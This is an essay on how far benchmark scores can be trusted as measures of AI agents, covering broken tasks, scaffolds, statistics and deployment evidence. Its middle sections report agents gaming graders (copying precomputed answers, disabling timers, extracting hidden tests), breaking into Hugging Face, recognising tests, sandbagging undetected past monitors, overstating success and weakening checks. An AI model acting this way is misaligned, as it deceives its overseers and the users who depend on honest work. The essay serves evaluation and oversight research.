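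SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, 731 of which are public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported another audit.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks that might be faulty, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

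A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figures also include tasks whose tests are so lenient that a model can pass them without a complete solution. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two reviews come to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the independent audit's range.

If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could score more than about 77%. The best score was 80.3%, so the top model must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the missing details or found the solutions somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

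### Near-perfect scores without solving a task

A program can score highly on many benchmarks without completing any of the tasks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated tool that searches for such weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks covering programming, websites and general computer use. On nine of them, it found ways to get a near-perfect score without solving a single task. Many of the benchmarks had several major flaws. In one recurring flaw, the grader relied on information the agent could change.

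The tool was designed to find these flaws, so its success doesn't mean that developers obtained their published scores this way. But a high score alone can't prove ability, so someone has to check how the agent earned it, especially since agents sometimes exploit graders without being asked to.

### The scaffold changes the score

Even on a faultless benchmark, the same model can get very different scores with different scaffolds. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives the model's results with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, much as Codex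 does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard scaffold at maximum effort. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

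OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest messages once the history became too long, so the model had to work out the game again and again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of deleting parts of it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra suggest a similar effect.

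These results also complicate the advice to clear an agent's history. Discarding old reasoning may have protected models from their earlier mistakes in the running-sum experiment, but in the puzzle games it removed what they had learned.

People can easily make the mistake of comparing scores from different scaffolds. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including an earlier one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's result came from the standard scaffold, where Astra scored 62.7%. That improvement is still very large, but much smaller than the headlines implied.

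ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard scaffold lets readers compare models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the software its developer designed for it. The most useful score for the travel company would come from the scaffold it plans to use.

### Chance, time limits and computing power

An agent's score also varies when testers repeat the same test. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, according to *CAST*. If an agent always passed a third of them, always failed a third and had an even chance on the rest, it would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points between runs. METR found roughly this pattern of passes and failures for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon. An agent that scored 54% might therefore be no better than one that scored 50%. Averaging three runs, as *J-tau* does, would reduce the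 standard deviation to about 2.4 points.

Chance matters most when the leading agents have similar scores. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that on many widely used benchmarks, the top agents now score close to the maximum and are often statistically indistinguishable.

A grader that is a language model can add more variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found unstable results in LiveMCPBench, where a model both writes the success criteria and judges whether the agent has met them. The same attempt can therefore pass in one evaluation and fail in the next.

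Testers also decide how much time and computing power the agent gets. Kirgis and colleagues report that small gains in efficiency can greatly raise accuracy when a time limit would otherwise cut runs short. In cybersecurity tests, agents kept improving as testers allowed them more tokens, and each tenfold increase added about the same amount to the score. A low score may therefore mean only that the agent ran out of time or tokens, which matters to the travel company if it would allow the agent more of them.

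Testers don't always run the same tasks either. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports results for only the 484 of the 500 problems that it has validated on its own computers. It also warns that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware used because it may affect the results. The Center also fixed faults in the testing software and checked its set-up by reproducing results that OpenAI had reported. Without such details, a reader can't tell whether two scores on the same benchmark are comparable.

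### What repairs cost

Developers can reply that these are ordinary faults, and that people have found and fixed many of them. CVE-Bench and *J-tau* show that corrections can make scores more accurate. Wang and colleagues also extended their tool to repair benchmarks. On four benchmarks that had no fundamental design flaws, it reduced the share of tasks that agents could pass by cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two, WebArena and OSWorld, had no such tasks left after at most three rounds of repairs. However, the researchers measured this with the same tool that had found the flaws, so another method might still succeed, as adaptive attacks did against defences that had passed fixed tests.

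Another remedy is to review logs, which Kirgis and colleagues argue costs far less than running more evaluations. Reviewers can discover that a model copied its solution or that the simulated customer gave false information. The paper also cites grading faults reported by other evaluators, including METR, which found that a scoring bug in its HCAST tasks had led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several prominent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, have begun to publish logs with their results, so outsiders can do some of the reviewing.

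Reviewing tasks by hand takes a lot of skilled labour. To create SWE-bench Verified, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and these 5,097 reviews still left about 82 serious flaws among the 500 problems chosen. The later audit of 138 problems took at least 828 more reviews, and the audit of SWE-bench Pro took another 1,430.

Checking tasks before release prevents some faulty scores from being published. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents deal with emotional customers, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand and found that 101 needed correction. OpenAI expects AI models to make such work cheaper. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, the review led by AI agents found most of the problems but classified 49 fewer tasks as broken than the engineers did.

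### How long a repaired benchmark lasts

OpenAI relied on SWE-bench Verified for about 18 months and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after about five months. Repairs can correct a faulty test, but they can't remove a published solution from a model's training data. A benchmark also becomes less useful when the best agents approach the maximum score or when the websites it depends on change. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), a paper on automated auditing, argues that a benchmark needs more than one review while it is in use.

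Newer benchmarks include some of these safeguards from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) follows the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its agents try to improve scientific machine-learning systems but can't access the final test data. A separate agent calculates the scores, and another inspects every run for cheating. The paper also reports how much results vary between runs. It lacks a comparison with human researchers, which it describes as the main gap.

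Private tasks can delay contamination. OpenAI uses them in GDPval, where experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, but it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. The travel company could build similar tasks from old refund requests, after removing customers' personal details. Its staff would have to confirm the right outcome for each request, including those the agent should refuse, and check a sample of the grader's decisions. They would also have to review the tasks whenever the fare rules changed, because a refund that was correct last year might now be a mistake.

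## What happens when the agent works on the test instead of the task?

A test with sound tasks and a correct answer key can still give a misleading score if the agent finds a way to pass without doing the tasks. Suppose the travel company tests its refund agent on old requests and leaves the correct refunds in a file the agent can open. The agent could pass by copying each amount without looking at the fare rules.

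Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. An open file that lets the agent do this is a fault in the test, but it does no harm until an agent uses it. The same test can therefore give an accurate score for an agent that ignores the file and a worthless score for one that exploits it.

### How training encourages it

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If a coding model finds a way to pass the tests without writing a working program, training strengthens that behaviour too.

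*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. They examined what OpenAI's o3 did when a person's instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a model earns no reward for its score in METR's tests, so a model that cheats there probably learned to do so in training. It may also be able to tell that the user would object. After o3 planned one such cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it consistently answered that its cheating did match what the user wanted.

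### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

In June 2026, reward hacking prevented METR from getting a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model. METR (2026) detected more cheating in Sol's runs on its software tasks than in those of any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

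METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | How often does the agent do the task as asked? |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | How often does it succeed when it doesn't cheat? |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given | How often does it get the grader to accept its work? |

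The 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the 270-hour figure were right, Sol would complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

A smaller example shows why the figures differ. Say the refund agent attempts 100 test requests. It handles 60 correctly, gets 15 wrong without cheating, and copies the other 25 answers from the file.

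The agent scores 60% if cheating counts as failure and 85% if it counts as success. The lower score suits a company that would reject copied work, but it may understate the agent's ability, since the agent may have been able to handle those 25 requests and only taken an easier route. The higher score partly measures the agent's skill at finding files.

Discarding the 25 requests gives 60 out of 75, or 80%. This is a fair estimate of ability if the agent cheats at random, but it is too high if the agent cheats mostly when it is stuck, because the discarded requests are then harder than the rest. For Sol, discarding runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the confidence interval became very wide.

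If the company had locked the file and the agent had tried every request honestly, it would have handled between 60 and 85 of them correctly. No scoring rule can narrow that range, because the agent never honestly tried the other 25. To narrow it, the company would have to lock the file and run those 25 requests again.

METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

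### How often agents cheat

In METR's 2025 results, the rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which works out to about 30% of runs or more, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run.

One task asked for a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing, so it appeared to take almost no time. METR suspects that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring program there, though the tasks were also harder and the scaffold was different. METR paid its human testers more for higher scores, but knew of only one who had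 cheated in a similar way.

Later audits found anything from a few cases to a majority:

- Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of METR's runs on an early version of the MirrorCode tasks, in February and March 2026.
- Cursor, which makes coding software, had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, also according to Rogero. It judged that the agent had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful runs.
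- *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity tests, cites an audit of the benchmark Cybench by Stein, Brown and colleagues. In 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), the agent had searched for published solutions or overwritten the tests.

These percentages measure different things. The MirrorCode figure includes failed attempts to cheat, while the other two cover only runs that passed. In its own tests, *Every Model Cheats* also counts failed attempts and web searches that name the challenge, so it would find more cheating than Stein, Brown and colleagues did in the same runs.

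*CheatBench* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, allows a fairer comparison because it gives every agent planned opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. These rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat in ordinary use, although IT Brew describes them as probabilities of cheating. For software tasks, for instance, the benchmark counts a task as cheating if the agent cheated in any recorded attempt. *CheatBench* also cautions that a low score shows only that the agent didn't take the opportunities the benchmark's designers had planned.

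Telling an agent not to cheat may not help much. METR added various instructions to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original wording, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote *CheatBench*, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes work. Newer models may follow such instructions better than o3 did.

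In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how they were scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident. OpenAI then built a test of whether agents go beyond what they are authorised to do when given a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

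### When an agent recognises a test

Astra's perfect result could mean that it respects limits, or that it recognised the test and behaved accordingly. Such recognition, called evaluation awareness, makes tests less informative if the model behaves differently when it believes the situation is real.

Suppose the refund agent never breaks a rule when it recognises a test, but breaks one in 5% of cases when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the company will measure a rate of

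(1 − a) × 5%

If the agent recognises 2% of tests, the company measures 4.9%, which is close to the true rate. If it recognises 90%, the company measures 0.5%, and real customers encounter violations at ten times that rate. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. In the example above, a rate of 20.6% would lower the measured figure only to about 4%. The rise is more worrying than the level because it suggests that training can make a model better at recognising the tests developers use to judge it.

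In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was being tested on and then looked for the encoded answers online. Rogero reports two successful attempts and 16 failed ones. METR's *Notes* describes a November 2026 study in which AI agents examined 36 tests of capability and 19 of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that the environment looked fake or that the task was a honeypot, a trap that tempts the model to misbehave.

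Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI distinguishes metagaming, in which the model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from oversight gaming, in which it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. A model that writes "this may be a test" and then does the job normally is only metagaming, so the rate of evaluation awareness doesn't show how often results are distorted.

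A model's written reasoning can also leave out important information. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. These conditions were artificial, and OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. But the results mean that even if a model's written reasoning rarely mentions being tested, the model may be aware of it more often. METR's study avoids this problem by testing whether models can recognize tests when asked, but that doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

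### Reading the transcripts

The most direct remedy is to read the transcripts of an agent's runs and check how it got its score, as Kirgis and colleagues did for τ-bench's airline tasks. METR does this before it publishes a time horizon. Without this check, Sol's time horizon would have been over 270 hours.

METR has used two methods to choose which transcripts people should read. One flags runs with suspiciously high scores, and the other has a second model look for cheating. Both raise many false alarms. When METR compared them on runs by an older Claude model, both caught the same two cases of cheating, the second model caught two more, and the score check caught one that the second model missed.

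Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. If the two methods worked independently, the estimated total would be 4 × 3 / 2, or six cases, of which METR found five. These counts are small, and a cheat that one method misses is probably hard for the other to detect too, so the true total could be higher. METR warned that it might be significantly underestimating the amount of cheating.

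Reviewers also have to decide what counts as reward hacking. In one task, agents often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because the agents might have learned to do it by cheating in training, but it acknowledged that the attempt may not really be cheating.

Reading a model's reasoning helps reviewers catch reward hacking when the reasoning is explicit about it. METR built a classifier to find such reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. METR then checked the highest-scoring cases by hand and confirmed that the model had been reasoning about reward hacking. Rogero cites a later benchmark in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification. In the other 28%, a reviewer would have had to recognise the cheating from the actions alone.

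Automatic review may get harder as agents improve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on a secret second task alongside their assigned one while another model monitored them. How often the monitor detected the secret task depended on the relative strength of the two models. A company that reviews a strong agent with a cheap, weaker model may therefore miss more than it expects.

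Developers could also penalise a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating. METR advises against relying on this, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. METR would rather developers use the monitor to find the fault in the grader and fix it. Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, since those models could have learned to hide them.

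### Hidden and fresh tests

Another remedy is to remove the weaknesses that the agent can exploit. The company can move its answer file to a computer the agent can't reach and run the grader there after the agent finishes. According to Rogero, researchers generally agree that tests with fewer weaknesses lead to less cheating. METR also found that o3 cheated far less where it couldn't see the scoring program.

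Hiding the answers works only if the agent can't get to them. Sol extracted information about tests that METR had meant to keep secret. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the commands its agents were using to find solutions on the code-hosting site GitHub, the agents tried others, according to Rogero. New tasks prevent an agent from finding old answers online, but they don't stop it from attacking the grader, and the agent may still recognise them as tests.

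Human graders can replace the scoring program, as when METR's staff judged evaluations that models had designed. The agent then has no scoring code to tamper with. But METR warns that a model trained to please any judge may learn to convince the judge rather than do what the user wanted.

### Tasks from real work

Tests drawn from actual use are harder to recognise because they lack the artificial details that reveal many tests. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks in a simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is better evidence than a handful of invented scenarios, but part of the difference could be because Astra is harder to monitor.

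Testing agents on real tasks can also correct an inflated idea of what they can do. In June, METR estimated Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours under its strictest scoring rule, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. The two sets of tasks contain different work, so the gap doesn't measure how much cheating had raised scores elsewhere.

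How a model behaves in public use is also evidence of its safety. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But that record covers only incidents that somebody noticed. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work.

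The travel company could combine these remedies by running the agent on new requests before staff have decided them. The agent would propose a refund without paying it, an employee would decide the case without seeing the proposal, and the company would compare the two. No answer file would exist yet, and the requests would be real, so they would not look like a test. Employees would still have to handle every request in the trial, and somebody would have to read the transcripts to catch an agent that proposed the right amount without checking the medical letter.

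## How much testing would show that an agent is reliable?

Suppose the travel company tests its refund agent on 100 realistic requests, using a grader that makes no mistakes, and all 100 refunds are correct. The agent may still be less than 99% reliable. An agent that handles only 97% of requests correctly has about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right.

### The number of trials

If an agent succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability p^n. To show that the success rate is above p, the company chooses n so large that an agent with a success rate of p or less would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect run:

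p^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

If the agent then completes all n trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is above p. When p is 99%, the formula gives 298.1, so the company needs 299 trials.

| Success rate to show | Trials needed, all successful | Time at 500 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| above 90% | 29 | less than a day |
| above 99% | 299 | less than a day |
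| above 99.9% | 2,995 | 6 days |
| above 99.99% | 29,956 | 60 days |
| above 99.9999% | about 3 million | 16 years |

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The three is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. The rule also works for periods of time, so the company needs three years without a serious mistake to show that the agent makes less than one a year on average.

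A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show 99% reliability from 299 to 473. The test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 requests, a tenth of the rate the company allows, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

Each trial has to use a different request. Suppose the agent always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1% of the total, and succeeds on the rest. If the company runs 50 requests six times each, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 is of that kind and all 300 results are correct. With 299 different requests, the chance of missing the problem is 5%.

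### The shortage of long tasks

Refund requests are short, and new ones arrive every day. A software company would find it much harder to show that an agent completes more than 99% of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The company would have to time people to know how long the tasks take. Timing one person once on each of 299 distinct tasks would take 2,392 hours, or about 60 working weeks. People also fail many long tasks. If one attempt in four succeeded, timing one success per task would take about 9,600 hours.

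METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

METR's collection from January 2026 falls far short of this. Of its 228 tasks, METR counts 31 that take eight hours or longer, and only five of those take 16 hours or longer. Few of the long tasks have measured human times. Completing all 31 would show that an agent's success rate is above 91%, and completing all five would show that it is above 55%. Even these figures assume that the tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will do.

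The choice of statistical model adds to the uncertainty. In a note from March, METR (2026) tried other reasonable ways of fitting the data. Most of them lowered the recent 50% horizons, and many raised the 80% horizons. The results mostly stayed within the published confidence intervals, but only because those intervals are so wide. The note expresses the most uncertainty about errors in the estimated task lengths.

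*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the time a task takes a person doesn't translate evenly into difficulty for an agent. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult. Progress from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends rechecking this relationship whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks.

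By February, agents were already close to the maximum score on the January collection, and METR (2026) said it would have to design longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in the November update, which let METR test stronger agents. However, Newsroom America describes the lengths of these tasks as estimates, which are weaker evidence than measured times.

### What aircraft engineers found

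Engineers faced the same statistical problem when computers began to control aircraft. The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), from NASA, calculated how long a test would take. A system allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion would run for about ten billion hours between failures on average. Engineers would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

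Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem from the other side and asked what a tester may believe after a period without failures. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system runs without failure for a further time t, after a time t₀ without failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A flawless week with the refund agent would thus give the travel company even odds of another flawless week, but only about a 2% chance of a flawless year. Prior knowledge, such as the developers' record of building similar systems that worked, can improve the odds, but it would have to be very strong. A tester who has 1,000 hours of results and wants even odds of a million hours without failure essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

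Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure became 3.7 times as long, but the total testing time became 11.7 times as long. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't.

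These arguments concern testing alone, and they assume a constant failure rate and test inputs that resemble those in real use. Butler and Finelli point out that even more testing is necessary if the failure rate changes over time.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid after 20 years. They objected to readers who had taken it to mean that nobody can prove reliability beyond a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers have the resources to gather.

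### How far this applies to agents

The travel company can accept far more than one failure in a billion. Showing that the agent handles more than 99.9% of refunds correctly takes six days' worth of requests. But the company may want a much lower rate for the worst mistakes, such as sending one passenger's records to another. If it tolerates only one of these in a million requests, it needs 16 years of testing.

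Simulation can shorten the testing. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely in use but run quickly in tests. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing could show that it meets the airliner requirement. The refund agent is somewhat similar, because a request arrives only every three minutes or so and the company can replay thousands at once.

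However, someone has to decide whether each answer was right. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very large tests practical, and that the main doubt was now whether the testing software and the standard used to judge the answers were correct. For an agent, these are the simulated customer and the grader, and both often contain errors. If the grader misses one serious mistake in ten, a perfect score on three million requests supports a slightly weaker claim about reliability.

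Agents are also harder to test than most aircraft software. In Butler and Finelli's model, a program's answer to a given input is either always right or always wrong, but an agent may answer the same request correctly today and incorrectly tomorrow. The supplier may also replace the agent's language model, and the airline may rewrite its fare rules. After such a change, earlier test results count only to the extent that the company has reason to believe the agent still behaves the same way.

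### Why random tests can't establish security

All of these calculations treat the test requests as a random sample of those the agent will receive, but an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Suppose one possible message in a million makes the agent pay a refund it shouldn't. A test of 2,995 random messages has a 99.7% chance of missing it, and the company would correctly conclude that the agent fails on fewer than one random message in 1,000. But an attacker who knows the message can make the agent fail every time.

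A larger sample doesn't solve this, because an agent's failure rate depends on where its inputs come from. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, which can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Adaptive attacks provide better evidence than random messages because the attackers search for weak spots, but the agent may still have weak spots that those attackers didn't find.

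### Do good test results predict good work?

A company choosing between agents may only need to know that the agent with the best test results will also do best with real customers, not each agent's exact failure rate. Researchers call this predictive validity, which *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) defines as the correlation between agents' ranking on a test and their ranking on new tasks outside it. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

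A competition led by IBM produced a striking example. Teams built agents for industrial maintenance, with tasks such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. They could see their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the best entries on 11 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar kinds of equipment. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, report two results:

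| | Planning track | Execution track |
|---|---|---|
| What teams could change | How the agent planned its work | How the software carried out a given plan |
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Average change from public to hidden score | −11.3 points | −1.4 points |

On the execution track, the public leader fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. The data are too limited to support the paper's conclusion that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". Although 149 teams had registered, the correlation rests on 13 entries with only five different public scores. With 11 scenarios, chance can move a score by about 15 points. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which has the same lead author, gives the correlation a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to +0.45, so the public ranking may have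 been moderately useful, useless or misleading. That paper treats the result as only suggestive.

Every team also had to use the same model, Llama-3-70B, so the competition compared the software around the model. Differences between models might carry over to new tasks better than differences in that software.

The evidence from the planning track is firmer. The public ranking was a fair guide to which agents would do better on the hidden scenarios, but the public scores were too high. If the travel company saw the same pattern with refund agents, it could use a benchmark to choose an agent but not to decide whether that agent was good enough.

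Benchmarks also differ in how well their scores predict performance elsewhere. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. They have proposed, but not yet run, a study of whether rankings persist on held-out tasks, on a different category of task, and after harmless changes such as rewording a request or renaming a machine.

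### Comparison with paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) is a more demanding test, made up of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, each with a known market value. In October 2025, the best agents could automate less than 3% of them, or at most seven projects. The best models were solving about three-quarters of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified at around that time, so anyone who had used that score to predict success in freelance work generally would have been badly wrong. The gap doesn't prove that either benchmark is faulty, because they contain different kinds of work. Agents have also improved since, so the 3% doesn't describe today's models.

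Naam thinks benchmarks overstate agents' abilities partly because their designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of the messiness of real work. METR has found evidence of this in its own research, where agents did worse on messier tasks and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Newsroom America reports that models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November update.

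### Evidence from deployment

Real-world use provides representative requests without extra work on test design. A company that already has people checking the agent's refunds can count the errors as it goes. As in a test, 2,995 checked refunds without a mistake show a success rate above 99.9%.

A system with a good record can still fail suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

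The company can limit its losses while it gathers evidence. It could let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 on its own and send the rest to staff. If the agent handled 500 small refunds a day and got 1% of them wrong, the company would lose at most about $250 a day. After enough correct refunds, the company could raise the limit, though small refunds may be simpler than large ones, so success at $50 doesn't guarantee success at $2,000. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini discussed a similar option for safety-critical systems, with milder requirements early in a system's life. They wanted the people in charge to present this openly as a decision about acceptable risk, instead of claiming more than the evidence supports.

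Companies could learn about rare mistakes much faster by sharing their records. If 100 travel companies used the same agent on similar requests, they would accumulate three million refunds in 60 days instead of the 16 years one company would need. They would have to report their failures honestly, including embarrassing ones. Littlewood and Strigini regretted that the software industry had missed this opportunity for two decades, and partly blamed commercial secrecy.

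Regulators don't specify how much evidence is enough. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods. El Filali and Bedar note that the Act gives little guidance on what those evaluations should contain. American standards also call for testing without specifying what would be enough.

### Guarantees from design

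Engineers need less testing if they build a system whose important properties they can prove. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that this works only if engineers plan for it from the start and keep the number of interacting parts low. For example, a programmer can check every path through the few lines of ordinary code needed to ensure that a refund goes to the original card, but nobody can prove that a language model will interpret every medical letter correctly.

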